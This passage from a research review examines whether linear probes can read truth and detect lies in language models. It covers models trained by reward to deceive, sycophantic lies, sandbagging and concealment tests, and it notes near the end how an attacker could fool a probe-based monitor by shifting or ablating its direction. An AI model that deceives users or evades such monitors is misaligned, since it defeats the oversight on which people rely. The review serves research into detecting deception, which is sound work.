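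Jayabahu then trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. An honest answer to an ally earned 1 point, and a false answer to a rival earned 1.5. After training, the model gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs. Fitting on both kinds of trial also worked in the other models, but the probe fitted only on ally trials did not always fail in them.

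| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, fitted on ally trials | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
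| Mistral-7B, fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, so about half their answers were false. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked the true bit mostly correctly, so perfect aliasing makes a reversed score possible but not inevitable. The score also depends on the layer. In the models with reversed scores whose layers Jayabahu plots, the ally-fitted probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

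It remains unclear what the reversed probes were tracking. The trained Gemma model always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so a probe for the prescribed answer and one for the model's own answer would look the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives a reason to think they may have tracked the model's own answer. It fitted a probe on a model's first answer, froze it, and followed its score after the user spoke again. The paper compares its result with earlier work in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

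Jayabahu lists two limits on the recovery of the truth. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial may have improved partly because it had more data, about 700 training examples against about 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and there was no comparison with equal numbers. More seriously, the system prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have found a copy of that text in the activations rather than anything the model worked out.

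To address the second limit, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe detects the result of a computation. However, the model deceived rivals on only some trials, and three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive reliably about an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, near-total reversal in a model that always deceives, has therefore been shown only for a stated bit and a one-letter answer.

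### Other ways to misinterpret a low score

Researchers often compare models or prompts by fitting a new probe for each one. Jayabahu did this for 14 versions of a prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as though some wordings had reversed the truth signal. But a single probe, fitted on one reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on every version. In the most extreme case, the probe fitted to that version scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified the held-out ally trials perfectly.

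Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on stated bits to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma model, and the AUROC fell to 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bits reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so refitting is needed to test whether any linear direction does.

A related ambiguity affects probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, like the Apollo probe. Their training labels record which instruction the model received, but users want to know whether it lied. If the two instructions appear equally often, and the deceptive one always asks for a lie, the labels agree at the rate

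½ [ (1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction ]

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its behavior matched the instruction about 78% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, which made the instruction labels and the lie labels identical. As a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the bit and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and new wordings. A probe can therefore score high on such data by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

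The obvious remedy is to fit the probe on both honest and deceptive examples, but this requires labelled examples of deception. These may not be available for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

### How the preceding text moves the score

The true bit in Jayabahu's game stays the same no matter who asks. In most conversations, though, earlier sentences carry evidence, so a good truth signal should sometimes respond to them. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how truth signals respond to earlier sentences in LLaMA-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

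They paired a hypothesis with a premise that supports or contradicts it. In one example, a prompt calls "Four children are playing in some water" a correct description of a picture, and then says of the same picture that "The children are wet". They defined

premise effect = p(hypothesis after the premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

where p is the probability of truth according to the probe. One logistic-regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B, trained without premises, gave answers to school science questions an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. This rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. These movements are reasonable, because the premises contain relevant facts.

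The controls replaced each premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should affect the probe's score, but both did. On average, random characters moved the logistic-regression probe's score 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and unrelated sentences moved it 0.90 times as far. For a difference-of-means probe, the figures were 0.68 and 0.79. Including premises in the training data lowered the logistic-regression figures to 0.52 and 0.58, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text.

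Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the signal follows what the text asserts or the model's own assessment of it, by changing the prompt to call each premise incorrect. This change should stop a supporting premise from raising the score if the signal follows the text, and should make no difference if it follows the model's assessment. The logistic-regression probe fell between these two predictions, at 0.59 after a supporting premise that the prompt called incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly than the base version to whether the prompt accepted or rejected the premise. The researchers take this to suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its assessment.

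The score may shift after a conversation because the model received evidence, because its signal follows whatever the text asserts, or because the added words moved the activation for no relevant reason. An experiment needs both irrelevant and rejected premises to tell these cases apart.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two possible outputs, true and false, has to give every sentence one of those labels, even nonsense. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such probes were often highly confident when labelling statements that were neither true nor false.

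In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used these statements to test how stable the boundary is in sixteen models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The statements were about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, they included fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and ones with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models' training text probably includes Bikini Bottom but can't include Norminsk.

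They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled the invented statements as true and trained the probe again on the same activations. To see how far the boundary had turned, they compared the old weights w with the new weights w′:

cosine similarity = (w · w′) / (|w| |w′|)

A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means it has turned by a right angle. For word definitions, the value was often close to 0.

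Relabelling the invented statements changed 4.8% of the probes' verdicts on cities, 12.2% on medical treatments and 40.6% on word definitions. Relabelling the fictional statements changed 1.1%, 1.3% and 8.2%. A possible explanation is that, in the activations, fictional statements form a separate group far from the true ones, while invented statements lie much closer to the true ones. For cities, the average distance from the true statements was 2.28 for fictional statements and 0.58 for invented ones. The researchers conclude that a model's familiarity with a subject stabilises the probes' boundary more than the form of the sentence does.

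Dies and colleagues call this property representational stability, and regard the large shifts as a weakness in how the models represent truth. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Labelling "Dostab is a scencer" as true trains the probe to find a different property, so the probe ought to change. A more worrying result is that, on word definitions, 32.7% of all verdicts switched from true to not true when they should have stayed the same.

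Even that figure depends on the models and the probe. In a larger analysis of 21 models, a similar relabelling switched only 4.1% of verdicts on word definitions from true to not true, and 10.9% the other way. When the team relabelled random noise as true, 73.3% of verdicts on word definitions switched from true to not true with a difference-of-means probe, against 3.9% with their main probe. They attribute the gap to the difference-of-means method, which relies on group averages that a batch of unusual examples can shift. An unstable boundary may therefore be due more to the probe than to the model.

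### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

All these failures might have a remedy in better data or a better probe. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, describes one that does not. The argument adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Take any probe that outputs TRUE or FALSE, and give it this sentence:

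"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE will be wrong about the sentence "This probe outputs FALSE for this sentence", which is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE. The argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, so it covers nonlinear probes as well as single directions. It only requires a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can.

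Jansma tried this on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Its scores were erratic on sentences like the one above. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 partly resolves the liar paradox. Let x be the degree to which "This sentence is not true" is true. Its negation has degree 1 − x, and since the sentence asserts its own negation, x = 1 − x, which gives a consistent score of ½. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still leads to a contradiction. If its score is below 0.5, what it asserts is true, so its score should be 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, what it asserts is false, so its score should be 0. Jansma shows that a consistent system has to exclude such sharp claims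 about scores, which makes its language less expressive.

Even if the probe can abstain, it won't identify every true sentence. If it abstains on "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence", it avoids an error, but the sentence is true and the probe has not labelled it TRUE.

The argument implies very little about ordinary factual statements. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not mention a probe, and its truth doesn't depend on any probe's output. A probe could in principle classify every such statement correctly and still fail on Jansma's sentence. The same construction also works against a person who has to call each sentence true or false, yet people can still check facts about capitals. The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence in English, but it doesn't show how often a probe will be wrong about medicine or geography, or that a truth direction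 is absent. On the ordinary test set, Jansma's own probe made mistakes only on arithmetic sentences such as "five times seven is thirty-five", which have nothing to do with Tarski's theorem.

### When a signal counts as a belief

Even a probe that avoids these problems might detect facts stored in a model without detecting anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A signal can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

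A signal is accurate if it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. It doesn't have to be right on every possible sentence, so Jansma's argument doesn't undermine this standard. Many probes meet it on settled facts. But accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because in Jayabahu's most extreme prompt comparison, two probes were equally accurate on ally trials and gave almost opposite rankings on rival trials.

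Coherence means that the signal respects logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also handle combinations and rephrasings of such statements. In an earlier test of Azaria and Mitchell's method on common facts, Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after some training on negation. The influence of irrelevant premises is further evidence against coherence, at least for the models and probes that Schouten and colleagues tested. Even a coherent signal might not track truth, because a signal for "most Westerners believe this" could follow much the same logical pattern as one for "this is true".

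The results of Dies and colleagues fit this heading less well. A coherent believer should keep most of its beliefs when it receives new information, but the model in their experiment received none. The researchers changed only the labels, so the result concerns the boundary that researchers draw through the activations.

Uniformity means that one method of reading works across subjects. This is partly a practical requirement, because a signal that needs a new probe for every subject can't show what a model represents where the answers are unknown. Jayabahu's frozen direction failed this test when it was moved from stated to inferred bits, though that result comes from one model and two narrow tasks.

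A model uses a truth signal if it relies on the signal, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. Jayabahu claims only that the true bit is recoverable. Schouten and colleagues come closer to showing use. In LLaMA-2-13B, they pushed the activations of supporting premises towards falsehood along a truth direction, and the probability that the hypothesis was true, measured along the same direction, fell by up to about ten percentage points. One statement's position along the direction therefore affects the position of a later one, but they did not measure the effect on the model's answers.

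## Whether one direction serves every kind of truth

A direction fitted on simple facts would be far more useful if it also worked on negated sentences, sums, ethical judgements and a model's own lies. Negated sentences provided the first clear evidence that it might not work on all of these.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. They trained it on other topics and tested it on statements about scientific facts, where its accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, and the classifier's accuracy on them was between 37% and 41%, which is worse than random guessing.

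These figures help narrow down what the probes had learned. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, suggests one possibility, the property "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would call every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score below 20%, because it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. The real probes' accuracy fell between these two levels.

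Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the original facts. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the added sentences made up only about 3% of the training set, so a probe could largely ignore them and still fit the training data well. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search. The resulting probes met the method's training conditions, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

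### An axis that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that leaves room for a general truth signal. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, which has two axes. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, the sides swap when the statement is negated. In symbols,

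activation ≈ average + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Four statements about Paris cover all the combinations:

| Statement | True? | Position along t_G (τ) | Position along t_P (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | +1 | −1 |
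| Paris is not in France. | No | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 when the sentence mentions France and −1 when it mentions Japan, so t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not".

A probe trained only on the two affirmative statements cannot separate the axes, and its ranking of negations depends on which axis is longer. Suppose the axes are at right angles and t_P is twice as long as t_G. The true affirmative statement is then at (1, 2) and the false one at (−1, −2), so the difference of means is (2, 4). Along this direction, the true negation, at (1, −2), scores −6 and the false negation, at (−1, 2), scores +6, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order. If the axes are equally long, both negations score zero. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks them correctly.

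Training on all four statements solves the problem because the two positions along t_P average out within both the true group and the false group, so the difference of means points along t_G alone. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes usually transferred better when the training data included statements and their opposites.

Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They report in their conference slides that a linear classifier trained on simple statements was 93.8% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model itself might lie. But negation is only one feature that can reverse a truth signal, and a direction that works on negated statements might still be reversed by another feature.

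### The plane at different depths

Bürger and colleagues based their analysis on a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks that need different numbers of steps:

| Task | Example |
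|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France, and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting for two countries, six cities | Of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. |
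| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new single facts. But on negated facts its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

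The relative strength of the two axes explains the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. This is close to the four-to-one ratio in the toy example with the longer t_P, which arises because variance grows with the square of length. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each axis accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G was stronger and t_P was fading. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane belongs to a transitional stage of the computation and is not a universal property of truth directions.

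They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. But a probe that detected only the word "not" would be at chance on the negated facts, because all of those sentences contain it. A score near 0 suggests instead that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, and that the model accounts for the negation later.

Depth can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's original result, because they read LLaMA 30B at layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, well past the middle. The small share of negations in their training data and the choice of model may each have contributed. Bao and colleagues found the same failure on every topic in LLaMA-2-7B and on fewer topics in more capable Llama models.

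### Why counting and arithmetic weaken the signal

For single facts, negations and pairs of facts, Poulis and colleagues could read truth almost perfectly from the early or middle layers. Counting statements about two cities followed the same pattern, perhaps because the model can check each city separately without counting. With five cities, the signal appeared in much later layers and was weaker, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three, and longer lists made little difference.

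A probe trained on the two-city task reached only 0.57 on the five-city task, so it missed most of the signal available there. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did well on new one-operation problems, worse on problems with two operations and worse still on those with three. Training on two operations didn't help much, since those probes stayed below 0.65 on three.

The truth direction also accounts for much less of the total variance in activations on harder tasks. At layer 25, its share was 17% for single facts, 1.1% for counting over five cities and 0.5% for sums with three operations.

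One likely reason is that the model has a fixed number of layers in which to work out whether a statement is true. To check the statement about five cities, it has to recall five countries, keep a count and compare the result with the number in the sentence. It can't write down intermediate results, because the probe reads its activations at the final full stop. The signal appears late if the calculation finishes late, and is missing if the calculation never finishes. In arithmetic, a rough estimate isn't enough, because the false answers differ from the correct ones by at most 10.

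Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so we can't tell how often the probe failed on questions the model could answer correctly. Harder statements are also longer, and length may itself affect the activations.

Even asking the model to judge a statement changes the truth direction. The team put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For tasks that only required recalling facts, the truth directions with these instructions were almost at right angles to those without them. Yet the instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on two operations transferred poorly to those factual tasks without the instructions, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with them. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence of the same length also turned the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer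 in the same way. In the Gemma models, the instructions mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts, so the effect varies by model family.

### One shared direction or many separate ones

All these statements were labelled true or false. Researchers who want to catch a model's mistakes have to check a wider range of text, such as summaries, trivia answers and solutions to maths problems, and they disagree about whether one direction can work for all of it.

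Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which cover three other kinds: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether each answer was correct. With Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy reached 77%.

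The variety of the data mattered far more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues take the results as support for a universal hyperplane, meaning a flat boundary between correct and incorrect answers that holds across tasks. But a logistic-regression probe scored 79% when its data included training examples from the test datasets, about ten points more than without them, so a large part of the signal was still specific to the task. Their probe also combined the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) from several layers, so its weights are not one direction in the residual stream that somebody could add or remove at a single layer.

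Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. A probe trained on one dataset worked on another if the two were similar, such as two collections of trivia, but usually failed otherwise. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh also gave poor results, even with a more elaborate probe made of 16 small neural networks.

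The researchers computed the cosine similarity between each pair of probes. Most values were below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so even a value of 0.3 would suggest that the probes share something.

The two studies also labelled different kinds of error. Liu and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, by picking incorrect options or having another model write convincing falsehoods. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own errors. A model may be able to detect a falsehood supplied to it, but it often makes its own errors because it lacks the information needed to answer. A probe trained on such errors may learn to detect signs of uncertainty in trivia or in maths, and those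 signs could well differ between subjects.

One of Azizian and colleagues' own results complicates their conclusion. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and adding the specialised probes' weights together worked about equally well. One direction could therefore serve every task they tried, as long as they had labelled examples from each.

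A probe that works on every task may be combining separate signals rather than detecting a common one. Suppose true and false biology answers have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false arithmetic answers have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two truth directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so a probe for either task is useless on the other. But their sum, (1, 1), classifies all four answers correctly.

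### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are partly right. On their account, a model's activations contain some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these. If it fails in other domains, its training data did not isolate a general direction, but one may still exist.

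They tested the idea mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with statements of five types:

- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the true and false versions for every type except the ethical one, which came from an existing dataset. The researchers removed ambiguous examples by hand.

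They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model science and maths questions with no context, then asked again after an introduction from a user who claimed relevant expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and introduction but had the user prefer the model's original answer. The 70B model was sycophantic in 8.5% of cases.

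The expectation-inverted dataset puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. This stretches the usual meaning of "lie", since a model that makes a true statement after this instruction has disobeyed it but hasn't tried to deceive the user. The dataset still helps separate literal truth from what the user expects.

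Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which a model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed or lied while playing a role. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, their AUROC was only about 0.55. A probe that followed literal truth would have scored close to 0 on the expectation-inverted set, and one that followed the user's expectations would have scored close to 1, so these probes did not consistently follow either. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types.

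A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist even when a probe trained on one domain fails on another. However, to do well on all the datasets, the single probe must classify a true statement as honest in most prompts but as a lie after an instruction to be dishonest, so it is hard to call it a detector of truth in the ordinary sense.

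The researchers then looked for both general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. This gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first had accuracies between 85% and 100%, depending on the domain, and the later ones also did well. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, the researchers still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to useless in the rest.

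In another test, researchers erased all the linear information about one truth type. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own data and still transferred to some domains, but no longer to others. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the largest role. Truth in this model therefore looks more like a set of overlapping signals than a single axis with a few exceptions.

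### Why ordinary angles mislead

Many of these probes transferred almost perfectly even though their directions appeared unrelated. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while the cosine similarity for most pairs of domains was near zero. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but the activations Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions and vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its score but can largely determine its cosine similarity with another probe.

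Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test activations actually vary:

weighted cosine = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first number in the activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, their weighted cosine is 0.998. Almost all the variation in both scores then comes from the first number, which both probes weight equally.

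Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, which relied on ordinary cosines. In their data, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it explained about 35% of the variation. The weighted cosine result doesn't undo their main finding, because they also directly observed probes failing to transfer.

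The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is already almost perfect there, a probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well. The measure also requires labels from the target domain to train a probe there. It can therefore explain why a probe transferred, but it can't predict that a probe will fail on a domain with no labels.

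### What chat training changes

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training. In the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B. The probes' directions were also more alike in the base versions than in the chat versions.

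Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their comparison is better evidence for the change in geometry than for the explanation, since they didn't reverse the change and measure whether the model became less sycophantic. The result is also more fragile in two pairs of Qwen models, where the difference appeared only when they put a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

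### Specific directions steered better

So far the evidence concerns reading. To find out whether the directions affect answers, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. An increase means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

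On average, the 14 domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about +5% and −7%. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one. Effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so it changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

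The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

The toy example with biology and arithmetic suggests why. Adding (1, 1) to a biology answer moves it along the biology direction, but also along the arithmetic direction, which is irrelevant at best. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that perhaps only the specific ones affect the output. They also note that the test favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data like the test questions, while the general direction also contained variation due to sycophancy. The experiment found small effects in one layer of one model, so it gives reason to doubt that the best direction for reading is also the best for writing, but it doesn't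 prove that general directions never work.

### Training on different types of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai provide a harder test of the idea that varied training data solves the problem. They took probes trained on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, separately and together, and tested them on four other kinds of lie: a model claiming a false identity, hiding the user's gender, choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions, and denying that it knows how to do something dangerous.

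No type of training lie gave the best results on every test, and the full mixture was not the best on any. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this. Moustafa and colleagues trained on a mixture of lie types and tested on others, much as Azizian and colleagues did when they left one dataset out of training. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets, and this variety improved results on unfamiliar tasks but did not close the gap either.

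The probes failed most strikingly on denials of dangerous knowledge. In Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, nearly all of them had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe modelled on Bürger and colleagues' plane did no better, at 0.14 and 0.15 in the two layers tested. Yet a probe trained on half of this dataset reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the model did contain the information needed to detect these lies, but the direction learned from other lies pointed the wrong way. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where AUROCs were mostly between 0.35 and 0.54.

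The choice of layer could also reverse the result. An ordinary linear probe on Mistral scored 0.64 on wrong answers to hazardous questions about a fifth of the way through the model, but 0.31 about two-thirds of the way through. On false claims of identity, it scored higher at the deeper layer, 0.84 compared with 0.76.

### Working with a single direction

A defender who monitors a model with one direction can trust the scores only on material similar to the data used to find that direction. On other material, the scores may be uninformative or reversed. Flipping the sign fixes reversed scores, but the defender needs labelled examples from the new domain to know that they are reversed.

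A more cautious cut-off makes a probe accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit a probe to accepting at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. With the ordinary cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and the rate varied widely between tasks. The strictest method lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

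The difficulty of an attack depends on its goal. An attacker who wants to deceive a monitor that uses a known direction only has to shift the activation along that direction, whatever the subject. To make the model give false answers, the attacker needs a direction that the model uses for those particular questions. A direction fitted on city names may have no effect on medical advice. One fitted on every subject may have only a small effect, and a different one from what its probe scores suggest, as with Ying and colleagues' general direction.

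Removing one direction doesn't erase the signal either. After Ying and colleagues removed their first general direction, they could train another probe on the remaining activations, and they repeated this several times. An attacker who ablates the monitor's direction would therefore disable that monitor, but a defender who noticed could fit a new one. Some directions may also survive changes to the model. Liu and colleagues' probes became about four to six points more accurate, without retraining, on a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to judge truthfulness. A direction that an attacker prepared on a public model might likewise work on a fine-tuned copy, though Liu and colleagues tested only reading and left intervention to future work.

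## Changing answers by editing activations

Researchers have changed models' answers by editing truth-related activations in at least six model families. The edits come closest to fully reversing answers when the model has only two words to choose from. Results on free text vary much more and are harder to interpret, because an answer can become more truthful just by claiming less.

### Adding a direction or projecting it out

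Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv. This raises the score of a linear probe with weights w by α(w · v) for every statement, so the gap between the scores of true and false statements does not change.

Ablation, or projecting a direction out, removes the gap between true and false statements along that direction. It replaces an activation h with h − (u · h) u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1, so every activation ends up at zero along u. The effect on the model's answer depends on where true and false statements sit relative to zero before the edit. If true statements sit at 6 and false ones at 0, the edit makes true statements look false and leaves false ones unchanged. If they sit at 3 and −3, both move to the midpoint between them.

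The effect of an edit also depends on the layer and token where it is applied. In the earliest layers, the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true, and near the last layer few computations remain for the edit to influence. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in five Qwen and Gemma models, an edit using a single direction had the most effect between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, and that the final token was the best position. The effect fell sharply in the last few layers.

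There is no formula for the best edit strength. Some researchers match it to the distance between the average activations for true and false statements, and others try a range of values and keep the one that scores best. A weak edit has no effect, and a very strong one can damage the text.

### From FALSE to TRUE in LLaMA-2

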